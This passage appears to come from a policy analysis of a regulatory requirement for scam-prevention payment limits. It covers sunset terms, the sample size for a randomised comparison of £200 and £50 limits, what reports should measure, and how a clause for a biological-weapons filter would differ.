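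5. The requirement ends on 1 April 2029 unless the regulator renews it, but continues for any provider that has not supplied the evidence in paragraph 2. The regulator may renew it only once without evidence that it reduces losses.

The random comparison should be large enough to be useful. Suppose 20 in every 10,000 users lose money to a scam in six months with the £200 limit, and 15 do with the £50 limit. A provider would need about 110,000 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and paragraph 2 guarantees at least 500,000.

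The reports cover all losses because scammers may respond by asking for £49. The share of requests refused helps show whether users read them, which matters because people who approve everything automatically get little protection. The comparison would not show whether an approval step is better than none, because both groups have one. To judge that, the regulator would have to rely on figures from the three months before the requirement begins, which are weaker evidence.

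A filter against biological weapons instructions would need a different clause. Nobody can count the attacks it prevents, so paragraph 2 would have to require test results and evidence on whether people it blocks can get the same help elsewhere. A lapse could do permanent harm, which is a good reason to reverse the default and keep the filter in place until the regulator decides otherwise. The legislature could limit this lock-in by requiring itself to vote on the rule after four years.
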